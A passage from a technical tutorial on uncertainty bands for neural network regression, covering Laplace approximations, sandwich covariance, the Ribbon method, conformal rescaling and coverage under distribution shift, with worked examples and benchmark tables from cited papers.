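$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f(x_i;\theta)\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$
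Call the resulting weights $\theta^*$. The second term is weight decay. On the Bayesian reading it is a normal prior on each weight, with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is the prior precision.
2. Measure the curvature of $\mathcal L$ at $\theta^*$, which is the matrix $H$ of its second derivatives.
3. Treat the weights as normally distributed around $\theta^*$ with covariance $H^{-1}$.
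4. For a new input $x$, compute the gradient $J(x)$ of the prediction with respect to the weights, and use it to carry the spread of the weights over to the output.

The last step gives the predictive variance

$$s^2(x) = J(x)\,H^{-1}J(x)^\top .$$

The function band is $f(x;\theta^*) \pm z\,s(x)$, and the observation band is $f(x;\theta^*) \pm z\sqrt{s^2(x)+\sigma^2}$. No retraining is necessary.

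In practice almost nobody uses the exact second derivatives. For a neural network they may not form a positive definite matrix, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes, and inverting such a matrix can give negative variances. The usual replacement is the Gauss–Newton matrix

$$H = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n J(x_i)^\top J(x_i) + \lambda I,$$

which leaves out the terms that contain second derivatives of the network itself. A new input gets a narrow band if its gradient resembles the gradients of many training points. The training errors do not appear in the formula at all, except through the estimate of $\sigma$, and this causes trouble later on.

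### One weight

Take the network from the dropout example again, $\hat y = wx$, with a true slope of 2 and training inputs of 1 or −1. Let the noise variance and the prior precision both be 1. Each training point adds 1 to the curvature, and so does the prior, which gives

$$H = n + 1, \qquad s(x) = \frac{|x|}{\sqrt{n+1}} .$$

At $x = 1$ the standard deviation is 0.71 with one data point and about 0.1 with 100. The dropout spread at a rate of 0.1 was 0.6 for any amount of data. (The model here is linear with normal noise, so the Laplace approximation is exact.)

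With 100 points, the 95% function band at $x=1$ has a half-width of about 0.2. This band is correct, but it contains only about 15% of noisy observations. The observation band has a half-width of 1.97 and contains the intended 95% of them.

Almost all of that 1.97 is noise. Leaving out the epistemic part would lower coverage of observations from 95.0% to 94.9%, and doubling it by mistake would raise coverage to 95.3%. So when data are plentiful, a coverage test on noisy observations is a very weak check on whether the Laplace part of the band is right.

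### The prior precision

With no data, $H$ in the example is $\lambda$, and the variance of the weight is $1/\lambda$. A similar case arises in practice because a network has many weights, and training data usually leave some combinations of them undetermined.

Add a second input to the example, so that $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and suppose that $x_2$ was zero at all 100 training points. The data then supply curvature for $w_1$ and none for $w_2$. The predictive variance is

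$$s^2(x) = \frac{x_1^2}{100+\lambda} + \frac{x_2^2}{\lambda} .$$

| Prior precision $\lambda$ | Spread at (1, 0), like the training data | Spread at (1, 1), unlike them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.100 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.0995 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.12 |

Changing $\lambda$ by a factor of 10,000 changes the first spread by about 30% and the second by a factor of about 80.

Each training point can add curvature in at most one new direction, so a network with more weights than data points must have directions like $w_2$. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor, Correia and colleagues, 2025) fits Boston house prices using a network with 13 inputs and one layer of 50 hidden units, which has 751 weights and biases for about 455 training points. In nearly 300 directions, the variance therefore comes from the prior alone, and it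 widens the band at any input whose gradient points partly along them.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* describes two common ways to choose $\lambda$. One is to try several values on validation data. In the two-input example, a validation set that resembles the training data also has $x_2 = 0$ everywhere, so it gives little basis for choosing between the values. The other is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. If the fitted slope for $x_1$ is 2, this gives a prior variance of about 4, the square of that slope, and the spread at (1, 1) becomes 2.0. The width for the unfamiliar input therefore comes from the size of the weight for the familiar one, which is a sensible guess but isn't supported by any data on $x_2$.

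For their larger data sets, Tailor and colleagues tried powers of ten from 0.01 to 10,000 for $\lambda$. One step on that grid changes the widths that depend on the prior by a factor of about 3.2.

### Full, factored and diagonal curvature

$H$ has one row and one column for every weight. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) uses a network with 98,801 weights to predict the release year of songs. The full $H$ for this network has nearly ten billion entries, which take up about 39 gigabytes in single precision. An image classifier in the same paper has 1.7 million weights, and its $H$ would need about 12 terabytes. Larger networks therefore need a form of $H$ that takes less memory, and the choice of form affects the width of the band.

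Kronecker factoring simplifies the curvature matrix in two ways, as *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes. It ignores the curvature between weights in different layers, and it approximates the curvature within a layer by the product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs, the second simplification reduces the number of entries from 1.6 billion to 80,000. Tailor and colleagues found that Kronecker factoring made the bands slightly narrower and increased the errors in coverage on the larger of their regression data sets.

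A diagonal approximation goes further and ignores all interaction between weights. Suppose the two inputs in the example were always equal in training, both 1 or both −1. The data then determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ but not the difference. With 100 points and $\lambda = 1$, the correct spread is 0.10 at (1, 1), where the prediction depends on the sum, and 1.41 at (1, −1), where it depends on the difference. The diagonal version gives 0.14 at both, which is 40% too wide at (1, 1), where there are training data, and ten times too narrow at (1, −1), where there are none.

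Keeping only the directions with the strongest curvature also saves memory, but the dropped directions have the largest variance. According to *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026), this makes predictions overconfident unless the approximation also keeps many directions with weak curvature.

### Linearised prediction or sampled weights

The formula for $s^2(x)$ assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the weights. One can avoid this assumption by drawing weights from the normal distribution, running the network with each draw and measuring the spread of the outputs, as with dropout, but this usually works worse.

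For example, the slope of the smallest two-layer network, $\hat y = vux$, is the product of two weights. If the true slope is 2, training with weight decay makes both weights about 1.41. Raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount barely changes the product, so the data add no curvature in that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance in that direction is 1, which allows changes large enough to alter the product.

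With 100 data points, the linearised version gives a slope of 1.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Sampling the weights gives a mean slope of about 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. Most of the sampled networks fit the training data badly, even though each was supposed to be a plausible fit. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the mean slope from sampling would be about −3.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes this failure as severe underfitting. It also gives the usual argument for linearising: the Gauss–Newton matrix is already computed as if the network were linear in its weights, so the prediction should be too. Zhang and colleagues add the practical reason that the average output over sampled weights generally differs from the original network's output, so the band is centred on a different prediction from the one in use.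 The linearised band stays centred on the original output.

Linearising takes one backward pass through the network for every output number, so a detector of cars and pedestrians that outputs nine numbers per object needs nine backward passes for each object. Zhang and colleagues instead move the weights a tiny distance in $k$ random directions drawn from the Laplace approximation and measure how the outputs change. This takes $k+1$ forward passes, however many objects there are.

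Linearisation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but it often has not. Tailor and colleagues describe a correction, called refinement, that solves for the minimum of the linearised network.

### Only the last layer

The common version that needs the least computation treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and holds all earlier weights at their trained values, as *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) defines it. The gradient $J(x)$ is then the outputs of the last hidden layer, which are the network's learned features, and $H$ is a small matrix.

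The objection is that the features may also be wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this as one of two limits of the method, along with the assumption that the posterior has a single peak. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty for this reason. At the same prior precision and noise, the last-layer variance cannot exceed the linearised variance for the whole network, because fixing the earlier weights is equivalent to conditioning the full model on their values, and conditioning cannot increase the variance of a normal distribution.

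The last-layer and full versions can give very different spreads. If the two-layer network has a second input $x_2$ that was zero throughout training, so that $\hat y = v(ux_1 + tx_2)$, weight decay drives $t$ to zero. The hidden unit then has the same output at (1, 1) as at (1, 0), and the last-layer spread is 0.10 at both. The full version gives 0.10 at (1, 0) and 1.4 at (1, 1), because it includes the uncertainty in $t$.

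(Even the 1.4 is partly arbitrary. Doubling $u$ and $t$ and halving $v$ leaves the function unchanged but halves the spread to 0.7. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* reports that this dependence on how the weights express a function can make the Laplace approximation unstable.)

In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) dispute that linearising the whole network, rather than only the last layer, matters in practice. They compared the two methods on nine standard regression data sets. The last-layer version had the better average likelihood on seven, though many of the differences were small, and the calibration errors were nearly identical. With a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model, the two methods separated right from wrong answers about equally well, and the last-layer version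 took a tenth of the time. They conclude that the uncertainty lies more in how a network uses its features than in the features themselves.

By contrast, Tailor and colleagues found that restricting the Laplace approximation to the last layer made its under-coverage much worse on their larger regression data sets. But when the task was to draw boxes around the faces of cats and dogs, their last-layer regions contained 94.5% of the true boxes, against a target of 90%.

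Scale may explain part of this disagreement. The last-layer band is narrower only if both versions use the same prior precision and noise, and tuning them separately for each version can make up the difference on average. The correction that Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues propose also supports this explanation. They use linear regression to predict the gradients for the earlier weights from the last-layer features, which is mathematically equivalent to a last-layer method with a wider prior, wider in some directions than in others. They prove that the corrected variance is never smaller than that of the standard last-layer version. But no change to the last-layer prior helps in the example above, where the features at the familiar and unfamiliar inputs are identical.

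Another remedy is to train several networks, which will learn different features. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) computes a last-layer Laplace variance for each member of an ensemble and combines these variances with the variation between members.

### Measured coverage and the noise model

Tailor and colleagues provide some of the most detailed coverage figures for Laplace bands on neural networks. They used the full Gauss–Newton matrix and linearised prediction on 12 regression data sets, and counted coverage as valid if it was within the range that chance would allow. At a target of 90%, the observation bands were valid on eight data sets, at 95% on four, and at 99% on two. Five of the twelve show the pattern:

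| Data set | Target 90% | Target 95% | Target 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 88.7% | 90.8% | 93.9% |
| Boston | 91.2% | 94.3% | 97.5% |
| Wine | 91.1% | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| Protein | 85.4% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Facebook 2 | 97.5% | 98.0% | 98.7% |

The failures at 99% occur because a Laplace band assumes a normal distribution, while real errors often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. Under this assumption, the 99% band is always 1.57 times as wide as the 90% band. On the yacht data, bands calibrated directly on held-out errors had to be 3.9 times as wide at 99% as at 90%.

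Outliers can also make the 90% band too wide, because they inflate the single noise estimate. Tailor and colleagues tested this with synthetic data in which a tenth of the observations had ten times the usual noise. The Laplace bands contained 94.5%, 95.2% and 96.6% of the values at the three targets. A constant band based only on a normal distribution with the correct overall noise variance, without any network uncertainty, would contain about 94%, 95% and 96%. The noise model therefore accounts for nearly all of the result, so these figures barely test the curvature.

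A flexible noise estimate can hide a failure of the function band. *When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) studies how to recover an unknown field from noisy measurements, using a model that is not a neural network and cannot represent the whole field. When coverage of the true field had halved, coverage of observations had changed by only 1.4 percentage points, because the estimated noise had grown to absorb the error.

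### Why curvature alone is not enough, and the sandwich

The function band itself can also have the wrong width. For example, in the earlier one-weight model, half of the training inputs might have size 1 and the other half size 3, with a noise variance of 0.1 at the small inputs and 1.9 at the large ones. The noise variance is still 1 on average, but the model assumes that it is 1 everywhere.

With 100 points and a negligible prior, the Laplace standard deviation for the slope is 0.045. The fitted slope's actual standard deviation between data sets is 0.059, because the large inputs have the most influence on the fit and also the most noise. A 95% function band therefore has a coverage of about 86%. If the small inputs are the noisy ones instead, the curvature is the same, but the true standard deviation is 0.024 and the band almost always contains the true function.

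The correct width follows from asking how the fitted weights would vary over fresh data sets. Let $g_i(\theta)$ be the gradient of the loss for training point $i$, and let $\theta^\dagger$ be the weights that would fit best with unlimited data. At the trained weights the gradients average to zero. Expanding that average around $\theta^\dagger$ gives

$$0 = \frac1n\sum_i g_i(\theta^*) \approx \frac1n\sum_i g_i(\theta^\dagger) + \bar H\,(\theta^* - \theta^\dagger),$$

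where $\bar H$ is the average curvature per data point. Solving for the error in the weights,

$$\theta^* - \theta^\dagger \approx -\bar H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i g_i(\theta^\dagger).$$

The sum on the right consists of independent terms with mean zero. If $\bar G$ is the average of $g_i g_i^\top$, the covariance of the weights is therefore

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\theta^*) \approx \frac1n\,\bar H^{-1}\,\bar G\,\bar H^{-1}.$$

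Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance because $\bar G$ sits between two copies of $\bar H^{-1}$. When the model is correct, $\bar G$ equals $\bar H$, and the expression reduces to $\bar H^{-1}/n$, the Laplace covariance without a prior. For squared error, $\bar G$ contains the squared training errors and $\bar H$ does not, so the sandwich covariance can reflect larger errors at larger inputs.

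The correction gives the right spread only around the best weights within the model. Someone who fits a straight line to a curve gets a valid band for the best straight line, but that band may miss the curve almost everywhere. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that such intervals should not be interpreted as targeting the true parameters. The derivation also assumes many more data points than weights. A network large enough to pass through all the training points has zero error on each of them, so $\bar G$ is zero and the sandwich band has no width.

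Tempering is a cruder alternative that widens the whole posterior by a single factor. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026), which is not about neural networks, reports that this factor is hard to choose reliably from the data in its setting.

### Ribbon

Gibson, Tipton and colleagues (2026), in *Ribbon*, apply the sandwich idea to neural networks. They start from the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives each training point a random weight, retrains the network on the reweighted data, and repeats this many times. The spread of the retrained networks' predictions is the uncertainty. Ribbon avoids the retraining by estimating where it would lead:

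$$\Delta\theta = -\bar H^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(w_i - \frac1n\Big)\,g_i .$$

Here the $w_i$ are the random weights of the data points, which are positive and add up to one. They come from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration parameter $\alpha$. The gradient of the prediction then carries $\Delta\theta$ to the output, as in the linearised Laplace approximation. Over many draws, the covariance of $\Delta\theta$ is

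$$\frac{1}{n\alpha+1}\,\bar H^{-1}\,\bar G\,\bar H^{-1} .$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is practically the sandwich. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the data weights more uneven and the band wider. Gibson and colleagues tune $\alpha$ on validation data until coverage reaches the target, so Ribbon changes both the shape and the scale of the Laplace approximation.

The first test is a sine curve with noise that grows as the input moves away from zero. All methods used a network with ten hidden units, trained on inputs between −π and π. The figures are the coverage of the true curve by 90% function bands, averaged over ten trials, and the time each method needed after the base network had finished training.

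| Method | Coverage, −π to π | Coverage, 4 to 6 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 17.7% | 37.3% | 2.1 |
| Bootstrap with retraining | 74.1% | 60.5% | 4.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.5% | 0.0% | 0.43 |
| Laplace | 75.3% | 74.5% | 0.01 |
| Ribbon | 90.2% | 86.1% | 0.03 |
| Bayesian network, sampled by simulation | 82.3% | 96.2% | 19 |

The networks in the deep ensemble were trained from different random starting weights, but here they evidently ended up almost the same. Gibson and colleagues caution against reading this as a general failure of ensembles. Dropout did well within the range of the data but missed the curve completely outside it.

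Ribbon clearly beats the Laplace approximation in this table, but it is less clear why. If the errors were roughly normal, multiplying the Laplace half-widths by 1.4 would bring both of its coverage figures to about 90%, and tuning $\alpha$ makes this kind of adjustment for Ribbon. Gibson and colleagues do not report results with $\alpha$ fixed at 1, which would show how much of the gain comes from the sandwich.

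The second test uses 64 hidden units to predict California house prices, with 90% observation bands. "Unusual" houses are those whose features lie far from the training average. The last column is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome; lower is better.

| Method | Typical houses | All houses | Unusual houses | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
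| Ribbon | 91.8% | 91.4% | 89.6% | 0.357 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7% | 91.4% | 90.0% | 0.393 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 0.359 |
| Laplace | 92.0% | 95.8% | 99.2% | 0.423 |

Ribbon and dropout are nearly tied, and this time the Laplace bands cover too much. Gibson and colleagues attribute the excess to their choices of curvature, prior precision and noise scale. That fits the earlier example of the unseen input, where the prior alone decided the width. The rows other than Laplace imply that a little under a fifth of the houses are unusual. At that share, the Laplace coverages of 92.0% and 99.2% would average to about 93%, but the table gives 95.8%, so at least one of the three figures is probably wrong. Gibson and colleagues tabulate no widths for either test, so we cannot tell from their coverage figures which method reached its coverage with the narrowest bands.

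The third test is handwritten digit recognition, where the output is a set of probabilities rather than a band. Ribbon and the Laplace approximation used the same curvature matrix and had nearly equal calibration errors of about 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the ensemble and 0.13 for dropout.

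## Rescaling bands to a target coverage

The dropout and Laplace bands described so far often missed their targets. The usual repair needs no retraining: measure on held-out data how large the errors are relative to the half-widths, then multiply every half-width by the same number, the scale factor. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe this for any quantity that is larger where a model is less certain, and list the variance of dropout passes as one choice. (Sarkar and colleagues instead brought their dropout bands for galaxies close to the target by tuning the dropout rate.)

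### Finding the scale factor

Let $1-\alpha$ be the target coverage. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ data points and keep them out of training.
2. For each one, divide the absolute error by the half-width: $r_i = |y_i - \hat f(x_i)| / b(x_i)$.
3. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest and take the one at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the scale factor $c$.
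4. For every new input, use the band $\hat f(x) \pm c\,b(x)$.

Take the steel beams from the first section, where the multipliers came from the test beams themselves. Suppose the engineer now simulates 99 more beams and sorts the ratios for the narrow bands. Around the 90th position, the (invented) list looks like this:

| Position | Error (mm) | Half-width (mm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.27 |
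| 89 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.29 |
| 90 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.35 |
| 91 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.42 |

For a 90% target, $k = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$, so the scale factor is 2.35. The bandwidth on the ten test beams rises from 1.1 to 2.6 mm, and the bands contain eight of the ten true values. If the factor computed from the same 99 beams for the wide bands is 0.21, their bandwidth drops from 13.5 to 2.8 mm and they contain nine of the ten true values.

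The 90th of the 99 ratios gives 90% coverage because adding the ratio of one new beam makes a list of 100. If the new beam comes from the same source as the others, its ratio is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. The band contains the true value exactly when that ratio is in one of the first 90 positions, which has a probability of 90%.

By the same argument, a 90% target needs at least nine points and a 99% target at least 99. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, and only an infinite band is guaranteed to reach the target coverage.

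### The split conformal guarantee

Statisticians call this split conformal prediction, because it splits the available data into one part for training and another for calibration. For a new point $(x, y)$, and as long as no two ratios are tied,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(|y - \hat f(x)| \le c\,b(x)\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower limit holds even with ties. Neither limit requires an accurate network, normal errors or reasonable original half-widths. The one assumption is that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one source satisfy this.

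The coverage probability is an average over calibration sets. With any one set, the coverage on unlimited test data will be somewhat above or below the target, and Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution. For a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 calibration points. With 1,000 points, the number they suggest for most purposes, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

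Second, the guarantee is only for marginal coverage, which is an average over inputs. In their example, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Bands that always contain the true value for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage.

For anyone comparing methods, the main consequence is that coverage after rescaling is almost worthless as a criterion. Any method with positive half-widths can reach any target, including one that draws its half-widths at random. If one method then covers 88% of a test set and another 92%, the calibration points may account for the gap. The comparison has to rest on width. (Half-widths of zero, which too few dropout passes can produce, are a real exception, because no factor can widen them.)

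### What one factor cannot change

Multiplying all the bands by the same factor does not change their relative widths. A band that is three times as wide at one input as at another is still three times as wide after rescaling, even if the errors at the first input are no larger.

In the one-weight network, rescaling can remove a large difference between the methods. Suppose half of the inputs have size 1 and half have size 3, there are 100 training points, and the noise has standard deviation 1 everywhere. The dropout spread at a rate of 0.1 is $0.6\,|x|$ and the Laplace spread is about $0.045\,|x|$, so the dropout spread is about 13 times as large. To cover 90% of noisy observations, dropout needs a multiplier of about 2.1 and Laplace needs one of about 29. Both bands then have a half-width of 1.28 at inputs of size 1 and 3.85 at inputs of size 3. If both are centred on the same accurate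 prediction, the bands are identical.

It is not a good band, though. It contains 80% of the observations at small inputs and practically all of them at large ones, because its width grows with the input and the noise does not. A constant band with half-width 1.645 has the same overall coverage and is 36% narrower. If the noise did grow in proportion to the input, the result would be the other way round. All four bands below cover 90% of observations:

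| Average half-width | Same noise everywhere | Noise proportional to input size |
|---|---|---|
| Band proportional to input size | 2.56 | 3.29 |
| Constant band | 1.645 | 3.85 |

A rescaled band outperforms a constant one only if it is wider where the errors are larger. In the first column, adding the noise variance to the Laplace band before rescaling would have corrected nearly all of the problem, because the resulting observation band has an almost constant width. A comparison should state which band was rescaled.

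Rescaling also removes the effect of some settings but not others. In this network, the dropout rate only scales the spread, so rescaling cancels its effect, apart from the bias in the prediction. The prior precision $\lambda$ of the Laplace approximation affects the spread far more at unfamiliar inputs than at familiar ones, so no single scale factor can undo its effect.

### Recalibration with a curve

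A rescaling factor is also specific to one target coverage. Where extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution, as in Tailor and colleagues' yacht data, a factor found at 90% would leave the 99% band far too narrow. One can find a new factor for each target, or correct all levels together, as Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) proposed in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*.

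Their method starts from a full forecast distribution with cumulative distribution function $F_x$. For each calibration point, it computes the level $F_{x_i}(y_i)$ at which the observed value fell. It then computes the share of calibration points whose level is at or below $p$, for every $p$, and fits an increasing curve $R(p)$ to these shares. The corrected cumulative distribution function is $R(F_x(y))$. For example, if only 80 of 100 observed values fall below the forecasts' 95% quantiles, the method relabels those quantiles as 80% quantiles. A 90% band runs between the original quantiles whose levels the curve maps to 5% and 95%.

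This is more flexible than a factor because it handles every target and can stretch the upper side of the band more than the lower. It does not give much more freedom over where the bands are wide. Dropout and Laplace forecasts are usually normal distributions with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and for these the corrected $q$-quantile is

$$\mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\Phi^{-1}\big(R^{-1}(q)\big).$$

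The last term is the same at every input, so at any one target the corrected width is still proportional to $\sigma(x)$. Like the factor, the curve cannot change the ratio of the widths at two inputs.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested recalibration on dropout networks with two layers of 128 units and a dropout rate of 0.5, using eight data sets. Their calibration error is the sum of the squared gaps between the nominal levels and the observed shares. Recalibration lowered this error on all eight data sets, from an average of 0.125 to 0.030. Learning the dropout rate with concrete dropout instead gave an average error of 0.146. They fitted the recalibration curve on the training data and saw no significant overfitting, but they recommend using separate data. They report no widths for these tests, but they warn that forecasts may become less sharp if the original ones were too narrow.

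In *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup*, Vavrek, MacDonald and Lai (2026) compare a single correction factor with a correction curve on the same dropout network. They study detector pulses in which up to 20 photons arrive too close together for the detector to separate them. The network estimates the fraction of the deposited energy that came from the signal source. They ran 200 dropout passes per pulse, fitted both corrections on half of the validation pulses and tested them on the other half. Their calibration error is the average absolute gap between coverage and target over many targets, so it is on a different scale from the one above.

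| Correction | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| One factor, 5.7 | 0.15 |
| Increasing curve | 0.05 |

The raw bands covered too little at every target. The factor more than halved the error, but coverage still rose unevenly with the target instead of following it. With the curve, the two nearly agreed up to a target of about 50%. (Vavrek and colleagues chose the factor to match the spread to the standard deviation of the errors. A factor taken from a quantile would have been right at one target by construction, and probably still wrong at others.)

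The average standard deviation rose from 0.035 to about 0.20, which Vavrek and colleagues call wide for a quantity between 0 and 1. It also seems wider than the errors require. The network's root mean square error was 0.145, so a constant standard deviation of 0.145 would have been about right overall. Presumably the dropout spread was far too small for some pulses, and the factor needed to cover them made the bands too wide for the rest. The spread was still somewhat informative, since errors were larger on average where it was larger.

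A lower calibration error is weak evidence of a better band. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, compared 13 measures of calibration on 26 data sets. Many of the measures gave conflicting results for the same recalibration, so a researcher could pick one that shows success.

### Conformalised dropout, before and after

In *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization*, Nava, Johny and colleagues (2026) report the coverage and width of dropout bands before and after calibration. For an 80% target, their uncalibrated band runs from the 10% to the 90% quantile of the dropout passes. They calibrate it by moving both quantiles outwards or inwards until the band contains 80% of the calibration points. They repeat this 20 times on each of five data sets, with 562 points for training, 188 for calibration and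 250 for testing.

The last two columns show a constant band calibrated on the absolute errors of a network without dropout uncertainty. Widths are full widths and can be compared only within a row.

| Data set | Coverage, raw | Coverage, calibrated | Width, raw | Width, calibrated | Coverage, constant | Width, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 67% | 81% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 87% | 1.05 |
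| GPU kernel speed | 53% | 77% | 0.52 | 0.93 | 85% | 0.65 |
| Superconductors | 45% | 80% | 0.45 | 1.09 | 79% | 1.12 |
| Blog comments | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.64 | 83% | 0.32 |
| News popularity | 68% | 81% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 83% | 0.91 |

The raw bands were expected to have low coverage because the passes contain no noise term. Calibration brought coverage to the target on four of the five data sets and made the bands 1.4 to 2.4 times as wide. On the kernel data, coverage reached only 77%, possibly because quantiles cannot move beyond the most extreme pass, whereas a scale factor can widen a band past that point.

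Nava and colleagues conclude that their method offers a balanced trade-off, with bands that adapt to the input. However, the calibrated dropout band was twice as wide as the constant band on the blog data and 43% wider on the kernel data, with lower coverage in both cases. It was clearly narrower on the concrete and news popularity data, and about as wide on the superconductor data.

Even this comparison may make dropout look better than it is, because correctly calibrated constant bands would be narrower. With 188 calibration points, the guarantee limits average coverage to 80.5%, but the constant bands averaged 87% on concrete and 85% on the kernel data. Over 20 runs, this excess is too large to be chance, so something in the procedure apparently made the bands too wide.

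### When the data shift after calibration

The guarantee no longer holds if new data come from a different source, and coverage can then fall far below the target. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports a test of calibrated bands for the tensile strength of steel, with a target coverage of 90%. When the test data came from a source left out of training and calibration, coverage was 37.6%, which is 52.4 percentage points below the target.

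*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, an earlier benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, showed the same problem across many image data sets. It did not include Monte Carlo dropout or the Laplace approximation. Every method was first calibrated to exactly 90% coverage on validation images by adding a constant to both ends of each band instead of multiplying, which makes the widths more alike. Without a shift, all five common methods stayed very close to 90% on test images. But when networks trained on images of 50 to 150 cells were tested on images of 1 to 200, coverage fell to about 59% for an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a variance. On six real-world data sets, with shifts such as a new hospital or another continent, none of the five methods reached 90%.

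Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, include dropout and vary the severity of the shift. They use seven engineering data sets and a 95% coverage target. Under the mild shift, the test data lean towards high or low values of a variable such as temperature but overlap with the training data. Under the severe shift, most of the test data lie beyond the training data. For example, models trained on concrete up to 28 days old predict the strength of older concrete. The severe shift is instead a new type of engine fault in one data set and a sensor's first winter in another.

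| Bands | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift | Full width under severe shift, as share of target range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process with a scale factor | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, not rescaled | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Constant band, calibrated | 96% | 89% | 48% | 0.22 |

The first two rows show that applying a scale factor corrected coverage when there was no shift and nearly corrected it under a mild shift, but recovered only five of the 25 missing points under a severe one. Under the severe shift, dropout had better coverage than the calibrated constant band, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bands, because the constant band surrounds the predictions of a tree model, which stay flat beyond the range of the training data.

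Exchangeability can also fail without any shift in conditions. One data set contains many measurements from each of several jet engines. When Lawal and colleagues drew calibration points at random from all rows, so that the same engines appeared in training and calibration, the rescaled Gaussian process covered 91% on new engines. When they set aside whole engines for calibration, it covered 96%. Errors are smaller on engines used in training than on new ones, so the random draw made the bands about 30% narrower and therefore more attractive in a comparison.

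Some methods give more weight to calibration points that resemble the new inputs, and return an infinite band if too few do. Lawal and colleagues found that this kept coverage at 95% under the mild shift, but under the severe shift the method returned an infinite band for 85% of the new inputs on average.

The alternative is to collect some true values under the new conditions and compute a new scale factor. This works best if the relative widths are still right. Under the severe shift, bands from an ensemble of five networks covered only 60% of the values, but their widths still rose with the errors (median rank correlation 0.65). Lawal and colleagues suggest that a factor fitted to errors from the new conditions could restore coverage and preserve that correlation. They did not test this, or whether a factor fitted before the shift would help.

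## Comparing methods at equal coverage: trade-off curves and interval scores

Under the severe shift in Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, Gaussian process bands covered 70% of the test values with an average full width of 0.56, and dropout bands covered 65% with an average width of 0.31. These figures do not show which method is better, because dropout bands widened to 70% coverage might still be narrower than the Gaussian process bands, or might need a width of 0.8. We can rank two methods only if one has both higher coverage and smaller width, or if we first rescale both to the same coverage.

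Comparing widths at equal coverage requires choosing a coverage level, and the ranking of methods at 90% may differ from the ranking at 50%. *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves* (Navrátil, Elder and colleagues, 2021) compares bands across all coverage levels. The interval score, an older measure, uses one target coverage and adds a penalty to the width for each observation outside the interval.

### The trade-off curve

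The Uncertainty Characteristics Curve shows how a method's miss rate falls as its bands get wider. It resembles the ROC curve for classifiers, which plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. Drawing it takes three steps:

1. For each test point, divide the absolute error by the half-width. This ratio is the smallest scale factor at which the band contains the true value.
2. Multiply all half-widths by that ratio, and record the bandwidth and the miss rate that result.
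3. Repeat for every test point and plot the pairs, with bandwidth on the horizontal axis and miss rate on the vertical one.

The curve starts at a miss rate of 100% for zero width and reaches zero once the bands contain every test value. A lower curve is better. The scale factors come from the test errors, so the curve shows the trade-off with hindsight and does not show whether the original bands had the right coverage.

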